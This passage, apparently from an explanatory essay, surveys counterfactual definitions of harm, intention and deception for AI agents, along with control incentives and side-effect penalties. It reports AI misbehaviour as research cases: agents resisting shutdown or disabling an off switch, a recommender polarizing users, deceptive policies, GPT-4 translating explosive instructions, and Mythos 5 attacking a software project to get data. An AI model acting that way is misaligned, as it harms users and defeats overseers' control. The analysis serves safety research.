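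Both methods require the people in the trial and in the records to be alike, including in what they would choose. Dawid and Senn think this is very unlikely in practice. They cite TARGET, a study of arthritis drugs in which some centres compared lumiracoxib with naproxen and others compared it with ibuprofen. The two parts had nearly identical protocols, but their patients differed at enrolment, and the results for patients who took lumiracoxib also differed between the parts. Differences between a trial and ordinary medical records are likely to be larger.

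Mueller and Pearl's example therefore doesn't show that detecting harm requires counterfactuals. But the proof covers only whether the data establish that any harm occurs, not how much. Neither method detects harm from the two treatments, because the range of possible harm starts at zero for each. An agent that penalizes harm needs an amount to put in its objective, and average effects generally give only a minimum. The agent can get a single figure from exceptional data, like the men's, or from an assumption about the mechanism.

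Assigning blame may still require counterfactuals. If a patient dies after either treatment, survival rates alone are consistent with any probability from 0 to 1 that the patient would have lived without it. The model with three hidden factors gives 0 for treatment 1 and 1/2 for treatment 2. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) argue that US malpractice law can do without counterfactuals, because they read it as holding a doctor liable only if the patient would certainly have lived without the treatment and would certainly die with it. Experiments could reveal that, since the untreated group would always survive and the treated group would always die. But a court that asks only whether the treatment probably caused the death needs a probability that experiments often can't supply.

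### Worse off than under what?

All these harm figures use no treatment as the default, and a different default changes them. In the model with three hidden factors, the expected harm is as follows.

| Action | Default: no treatment | Default: treatment 1 | Default: treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 |

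If treatment 2 is the default, treatment 1 harms the 16% of patients who would die with it but live with treatment 2. A harm-averse agent would then choose treatment 2. The penalty that made the agent avoid causing allergic reactions would therefore make it keep causing them if the treatment responsible were already established practice.

Richens and colleagues let whoever asks the question choose the default, much as a researcher chooses what to compare a drug with. They argue that everyday judgments of harm also imply a default. If Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs, she has only failed to benefit him, but if she is a shop assistant and he has already paid for them, she has harmed him. Likewise, a passer-by who doesn't treat a sick stranger fails to benefit them, whereas a doctor with a duty to give treatment 1 does harm by withholding it.

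What the agent is supposed to do isn't always the right default, although these examples suggest it. Suppose a doctor follows official guidelines, gives treatment 2, and the patient dies of an allergic reaction. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues say the natural comparison here is with no treatment, because the question is what the drug did rather than whether the doctor behaved properly. They don't offer a general rule for choosing a default, so the designer of an autonomous agent would have to choose one for each kind of decision.

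Sometimes the designer must also decide which consequences count. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Bob has $2 and Eve is about to steal it all. Alice steals $1 first, which deters Eve. Bob ends up with $1 more than if Alice had done nothing, so by the basic definition she hasn't harmed him. To get the expected answer, Richens and colleagues exclude the effect of Alice's theft on Eve. If Alice had stolen nothing and Eve had still not acted, Bob would have kept $2, so Alice did $1 of harm.

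In another case, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't stop her, shoots Bob so that he dies painlessly. The causal structure is the same, but here they include the effect on Eve and conclude that Alice didn't harm Bob overall. Both verdicts are plausible, but an agent can't determine from the causal model which effects to include, since the model is the same in both cases.

### A rival definition based on actual causes

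Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a different definition in 2022, which uses the Halpern–Pearl account of actual causes. As Richens and colleagues describe it, an action harms someone if the person ends up below a default level of utility, the action rather than some alternative caused this outcome, and the alternative would have led to a better one. The definition compares the action with every alternative instead of one default action. It also handles preemption without requiring the user to choose which effects count, because the Halpern–Pearl account already allows other facts to be held fixed.

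Richens and colleagues object that this can count a harmless choice as harm. In their example, a soldier is drowning while two enemy snipers watch. One will shoot if an officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sniper didn't fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer's inaction counts as a cause of the death and as harm. But the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

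They also note that treatment 1 does harm under a quantitative version of the definition, because some patients who die with it would have survived with treatment 2. Doctors would more naturally call treatment 1 less effective for those patients. The rival definition is also hard to compute because it requires searching through alternative actions and sets of facts to hold fixed.

According to Richens and colleagues, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern object that measuring harm against a default action can excuse a standard treatment that hurts a patient, and that there is no rule for when to leave out some of an action's effects. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a point of comparison and doesn't imply that the default action is good. That answers the first objection, but the missing rule is still a gap. The rival definition from Beckers and colleagues has a similar gap, since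 someone has to set the default level of utility. If Alice steals money from Bob and a colleague replaces it, Bob ends up where he started. The definition then implies that the theft did no harm, unless the default level is higher than what Bob had originally.

### What an agent's behaviour reveals about the harm it expects

A regulator might want to know whether an AI system expects its decisions to harm people. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study how much an observer could learn about this by watching the system act. They assume that the system chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility in an internal causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where it is observed. They prove that, under these assumptions, the observer can only put bounds on how much counterfactual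 harm the system believes its decisions cause.

For example, a medical agent that knows the survival rates for treatment 2 could believe that the treatment kills nobody who would otherwise have lived, or that it kills 20% of patients, all of whom would otherwise have lived. If the agent maximizes survival, it will make the same choices whichever it believes.

Their result for fairness is more discouraging. They consider how much the agent thinks a person's expected outcome would change if that person belonged to a different group, such as another sex or race. When outcomes run from 0 to 1, the range of beliefs that fit the agent's behaviour always has a width of 1 and includes zero. An observer can therefore never rule out that the agent believes it is being perfectly fair.

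These limits apply to an agent whose beliefs about harm don't influence its choices. Testers could learn more from an agent with a harm penalty. If they could vary λ, and the agent switched from treatment 2 to no treatment when λ passed 3, they could infer that it expected the treatment to kill 10% of patients who would otherwise have lived. They would still need other evidence to tell whether the agent was right.

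## Intention, deception and side effects defined by counterfactuals

A doctor can give a treatment that she expects to kill some patients without intending to kill anyone. Whether an agent intends an outcome depends on why it acts, and the reasons an AI system states may not be its actual reasons. Researchers have therefore tried to define intention, deception and related notions by asking what an agent would have done, or gained, if things had been different.

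### Intention

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) proposes that, roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. To test for this, we suppose that the outcome will occur whatever the agent does, and check whether another action then becomes at least as good as the one it chose.

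In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Suppose the payout is worth 10 to Bob, the garage 4 and the car nothing.

| What will happen anyway | Value of burning the garage | Value of leaving it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 | 0 |
| Bob gets the payout | 6 | 10 |
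| The car burns | 6 | 0 |

Bob intends to get the payout, because he would leave the garage alone if the payout were coming anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, since he would still start the fire if the car were going to burn anyway. The same test applies to steps towards a goal. A robot that resists shutdown so it can fetch coffee intends to stay on, because it wouldn't resist if nothing could switch it off.

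This definition of intention is narrower than some legal ones. Under it, someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it doesn't intend the passengers' deaths, though the law may treat near-certain side effects as indirectly intended.

An agent may also have several reasons for an action. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Louis plants a bomb to kill two people, and each death is worth 50 to him. If one of them were going to die anyway, planting the bomb would still be worth 100 and not planting it only 50, so the simple test implies that he intends neither death. The full definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that would together remove the agent's reason to act if they were going to happen anyway. Here that set contains both deaths, so Louis intends both.

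Ward and colleagues found that the 2018 version can imply that an agent intends its best possible outcome even if the agent can't influence it. Suppose a video recommender gets reward whenever its user is watching, and sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running. This is the best outcome for the recommender, but it can't make the user fall asleep. Ward and colleagues count an outcome as intended only in the circumstances where the agent's choice brings it about. They prove that, in the agent's own model of the world, the choice is then an actual cause of the outcome in the Halpern–Pearl sense.

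In a harder variant of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, whoever diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him, because the collision would stop the trolley even if he survived. If one variable stands for both, the same person intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable suits someone who can't imagine the man surviving, and accept that intention depends on the model.

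What an agent intends also depends on which alternative the action is compared with. Suppose a man chooses between two jobs with the same pay. One would impress his girlfriend, and the other would please his parents. He takes the first. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn money and to impress her, but compared with taking the other job, he intends only to impress her.

### Testing for intention

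Nobody can read an AI system's causal model directly, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test, which makes the outcome happen whatever the agent does and checks whether the agent then behaves differently. They prove that this test agrees with the definition if the agent always chooses the best action after any such intervention and departs from its usual policy only when it gains by doing so.

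The test has been applied to CoinRun, a video game in which researchers had trained an agent to collect a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so it hadn't been running there to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course when the coin was moved.

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4. They told it to make the user say "banana", and GPT-4 began hinting at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user mentioned a banana first, but not if the user mentioned an apple. These are single conversations, so they illustrate the method but don't show how reliably the model behaves this way.

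In one conversation, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped helping once the user already knew how. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-4 may not have registered what it was translating until the user named it, or that the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence did more than tell GPT-4 that the user already knew how to make the explosive.

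The same approach could help explain the July 2026 incident in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project while trying to retrieve protected data. Testers could replay the incident, give the model the data partway through, and see whether it abandoned the attack. If it did, that would be evidence that it was attacking to get the data, unless receiving the data also made it suspect that it was being tested.

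### Deception

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues extended this approach to deception in 2023. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition. Agent S deceives agent T about a statement if three conditions hold:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes the statement, and it is false.
3. S does not believe the statement.

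Belief is also defined by behaviour here. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the statement to be false.

In their example, an army is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise. The army knows which it is, but its enemy doesn't. The enemy wants to attack only a weak army, and attacks if it sees a retreat. The army gets a utility of 2 for avoiding an attack, and 1 for doing what suits its strength, which is to defend when strong and retreat when weak.

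| The army's policy | When strong | When weak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend only when strong (honest) | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Defend only when strong, if the enemy would never attack | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

Always defending works slightly better for the army than the honest policy. If the enemy were never going to attack, the army would switch to the honest policy, so it defends when weak in order to prevent an attack. The enemy then holds back as it would if it had seen a strong army, so it falsely believes the army is strong, and the army doesn't share that belief.

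The definition can go wrong because the first condition concerns T's decision, not T's belief. Suppose a shop assistant persuades a customer to buy an umbrella, but she buys it only because she has always assumed the brand is Italian. The assistant knows it isn't and doesn't say so. All three conditions hold, although the assistant did nothing to create the mistake. Philosophers disagree about such cases. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) notes that some require an intention to deceive, while others count maintaining a false belief as deception and give weight to omissions.

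Sahbane and colleagues compared two ways to prevent deception. One trains the agent as if it couldn't influence the other agent's decision. This made the agent honest in the first game, where it played an army. The method failed in the second game, where the agent could earn reward only by giving the other agent useful information, because an agent trained as if it had no influence had nothing to learn. The other method checks each new policy in every possible situation and rejects it if it deceives in any of them. This produced the best honest policy in both games, but it is feasible only when there are few situations to check.

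### Deception in language models

Some recent work avoids the concept of intention. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) defines deception by its function, as misrepresentation that can change what the recipient does, usually to the deceiver's benefit. It leaves out intention on the grounds that researchers don't yet know whether the concept is useful for language models. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue* reports that training models against "belief misalignment", a measure of how far a listener's beliefs end up from the truth, significantly reduced deception.

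A definition of deception that leaves out intention is enough for measuring how often models mislead people, but it is less useful for finding a model that would deceive its developers whenever that served its goals and behave well otherwise. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that identifying such strategic deception requires claims about what the model would do in other situations. They use the analogy of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be exploiting its owner's beliefs, or it may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, the second explanation is more likely.

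Testers can similarly vary a language model's prompt, but Smith and colleagues describe two ways this can mislead them. A prompt that sets up a deceptive scenario may lead the model to play a character without aiming to mislead anyone. A prompt can also change what the model believes, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers can still be honest. Smith and colleagues conclude that researchers lack the clearly labelled examples needed to test whether a deception detector works.

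*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates the problem with a system that tosses two coins. One determines whether it will trade on inside information, and the other whether it will admit to doing so. A quarter of the time, it states that it will trade and hide the fact. This looks like deceit, but neither coin has anything to do with misleading anyone.

To rule out such explanations, Shkolnikov compares two falsehoods. A model that made an illegal trade can protect its profit by denying it, but a model that made no trade gains nothing by confessing to one. If a model favours the false answer only when it gains from the lie, the benefit of misleading someone is probably part of the reason. The test uses the probabilities the model assigns to each answer, because random sampling occasionally produces a lie even when the model strongly favours the truth.

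In experiments on two families of open-weight models, Shkolnikov found that behaviour can look deceptive without the mechanism proposed to explain it. But in other experiments, changing what the recipient knew did change the model's preference for deceiving. Shkolnikov adds that even this doesn't show the model came up with the strategy, which may have come from its training data or its prompt. The strategy's origin matters for deciding what to fix, but it doesn't affect whether the model intends to deceive under Ward and colleagues' definition, by which a hired killer intends the victim's death no matter whose idea it was.

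### Incentives to control people

Designers would prefer to find a bad incentive before training a system. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define an instrumental control incentive for this purpose. Take the decision that a best policy makes, but give some variable X the value it would have had under another decision d. The agent has an incentive to control X if, for every best policy, some such change would alter its expected utility:

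E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

The main example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Suppose moderate posts keep a user's opinions moderate, polarizing posts make them extreme, and the user clicks at the following rates.

| Posts | If the user's opinions are moderate | If the user's opinions are extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 40% | 20% |
| Polarizing | 30% | 70% |

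Moderate posts get a 40% click rate and polarizing posts get 70%, so the system shows polarizing posts. If the user saw those same posts but had the opinions that moderate posts would have produced, the click rate would drop to 30%. The system therefore has an incentive to control the user's opinions. In this case, the whole advantage of polarizing posts comes from changing those opinions, since a moderate user prefers moderate posts.

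Everitt and colleagues prove that such an incentive is possible only if the causal diagram has a path from the decision, through the variable, to the reward. They propose cutting the path by rewarding the system for the clicks it would have received if the user's opinions hadn't changed. The system then compares 40% with 30% and shows moderate posts.

The redesigned system has no reason to change or protect users' opinions. If moderate users click on funny conspiracy videos 50% of the time, it will show those videos, even if they make people's opinions extreme. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) therefore adds the concept of an impact incentive, which covers an agent's influence on a variable whether that influence serves the agent's goal or is only a side effect.

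The reward also has to predict the clicks of a user whose opinions really are unchanged. If the prediction model learns from people who have already seen hundreds of recommended posts, it will also learn the effects of those posts. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it on posts offered one at a time, but this would rule out most of the data a real service collects.

Leaving a variable out of the diagram can also restore the incentive. Suppose polarizing posts change users' opinions and also lead them to follow angry accounts. The designers calculate the reward using the users' original opinions but forget about the accounts. The prediction model must then estimate how often moderate people who follow angry accounts will click. Few such people exist, and if most of them are journalists who click on everything, the system will again get a higher reward by showing polarizing posts.

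A similar construction could make an agent indifferent to its stop button by calculating its reward as though pressing the button made no difference. The agent would then gain nothing by preventing anyone from pressing the button, but it might still damage the button by accident. Carey's analysis of shutdown shows that other factors matter besides the agent's incentives. In this model, a system is certain not to harm its overseer if it is obedient and cautious and the overseer is vigilant.

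### Side effects and the world without the agent

Designers can't list every variable that an agent should leave alone. An alternative is to penalize the agent for any difference it makes beyond its task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty at each step:

reward − β × (distance between the current state and a baseline state)

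The number β sets how much side effects matter. As with the default action in measures of harm, the results depend on the baseline.

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. This works if only the agent changes things, but an agent in a busy place will try to stop other people from changing things. In one test, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. With this baseline, two of the three penalties that Krakovna and colleagues tried led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, because the customer can't undo eating it.

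An inaction baseline is instead the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. But suppose a vase on the belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so after the rescue the agent is penalized for the difference for as long as the vase stays whole. The agent can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break.

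A stepwise baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing in its latest step only. Suppose the agent receives a penalty of 2 for each step that differs from the baseline, 15 steps remain after the rescue, and putting the vase back ends the difference after 3 steps.

| Baseline | Leave the vase safe | Put it back |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction since the start | 50 − 30 = 20 | 50 − 6 = 44 |
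| Inaction in the latest step | 50 − 2 = 48 | 50 − 2 − 2 = 46 |

With the stepwise baseline, the agent incurs one penalty for rescuing the vase and would incur another for putting it back on the belt. The second penalty requires looking ahead, since the vase is still whole when it lands on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues therefore imagine the agent doing nothing from then on, both in the real state and in the baseline, and compare the outcomes.

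The penalty also depends on how the difference from the baseline is measured. If it depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, it reaches its maximum after any irreversible act, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is no larger than for breaking one. The proposed alternative, relative reachability, averages over all states how much harder each has become to reach. With this penalty and the stepwise baseline, the agent avoided taking the sushi, putting the vase back, and pushing a box into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it. The results were less reassuring in a test with an off switch. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch when the penalty counted only lost options, but not when it counted any change.

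The stepwise baseline is also limited, because doing nothing isn't always harmless. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing for a moment, it crashes. The agent is therefore not penalized for spilling coffee over the seats, since a crash would be worse. A baseline of following the road would solve this, but somebody would have to find an equivalent for every task.

These experiments used small grid worlds and gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. In a world with chance events, the agent would also need to couple this baseline correctly to the actual world. Suppose a gust of wind breaks a vase half the time, whatever the agent does. If the agent samples the wind again for the baseline, the two worlds will differ half the time, and it will be penalized for differences caused by the wind. To avoid this, it has to infer what the wind did and keep it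 the same in the baseline, as in any hindsight counterfactual.

### Different ways to suppose the same thing

All these definitions require an agent or its designer to suppose that something is different, and there are several ways to do that. For example, a bank might tell an automated loan officer to assess an applicant as if she had never gone bankrupt, when her file contains the accounts of her failed business and a letter from the bankruptcy court.

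| How the system supposes "no bankruptcy" | What it may conclude |
|---|---|
| Sets the fact by intervention, but still treats the letter as evidence | Somebody forged the letter, so it refuses the loan |
| Treats it as something it has learned | Somebody must have paid the business's debts, so she has a rich backer |
| Imagines the most similar world without a bankruptcy | There is no letter, and it judges her on the rest of the file |
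| Reasons like a similar officer who doesn't know her history | It judges her as an ordinary applicant |

The bank probably wants one of the last two. Pearl's three steps also avoid the imaginary forgery, because they use the letter only to infer the hidden factors and then recompute what the file would contain. But they keep the failed business, which came before the bankruptcy, and the bank may not want that. The instruction is ambiguous, so the designer has to decide what the supposition is for.

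### Using the same knowledge to manipulate

To reward a recommender for the clicks it would get if users' opinions stayed unchanged, designers need a model of how opinions affect clicks. To check whether the recommender has an incentive to change opinions, they also need to know how posts affect opinions. A system that maximizes actual clicks could use the same knowledge to pick the posts that change people in the ways that most increase clicks. For example, the 70% click rate in the table shows designers that the incentive exists, and it is also the reason such a system would manipulate users.

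Some evidence suggests that skill at modelling people and skill at deceiving them go together. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an agent can't intentionally create a false belief without understanding that others can have false beliefs. It describes a 2023 study of the game Hoodwinked, in which killers controlled by GPT-4 escaped detection more often than killers controlled by smaller models. In a 2024 study of the game Werewolf, a system built on GPT-4 won as often as human players in the deceptive role. But larger models are better at many things, so these results don't show that predicting people's reactions explains the models' success. The systems studied are also well behind current ones.

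A manipulator can find the message that works on most people by forward prediction alone, but hindsight could help it target one person. If someone ignores a flattering message, a system could infer what that reveals about them and work out whether a frightening one would have succeeded. A good tutor reasons the same way about which explanation would have helped a confused student, so training a system not to make such inferences would also make it a worse teacher.
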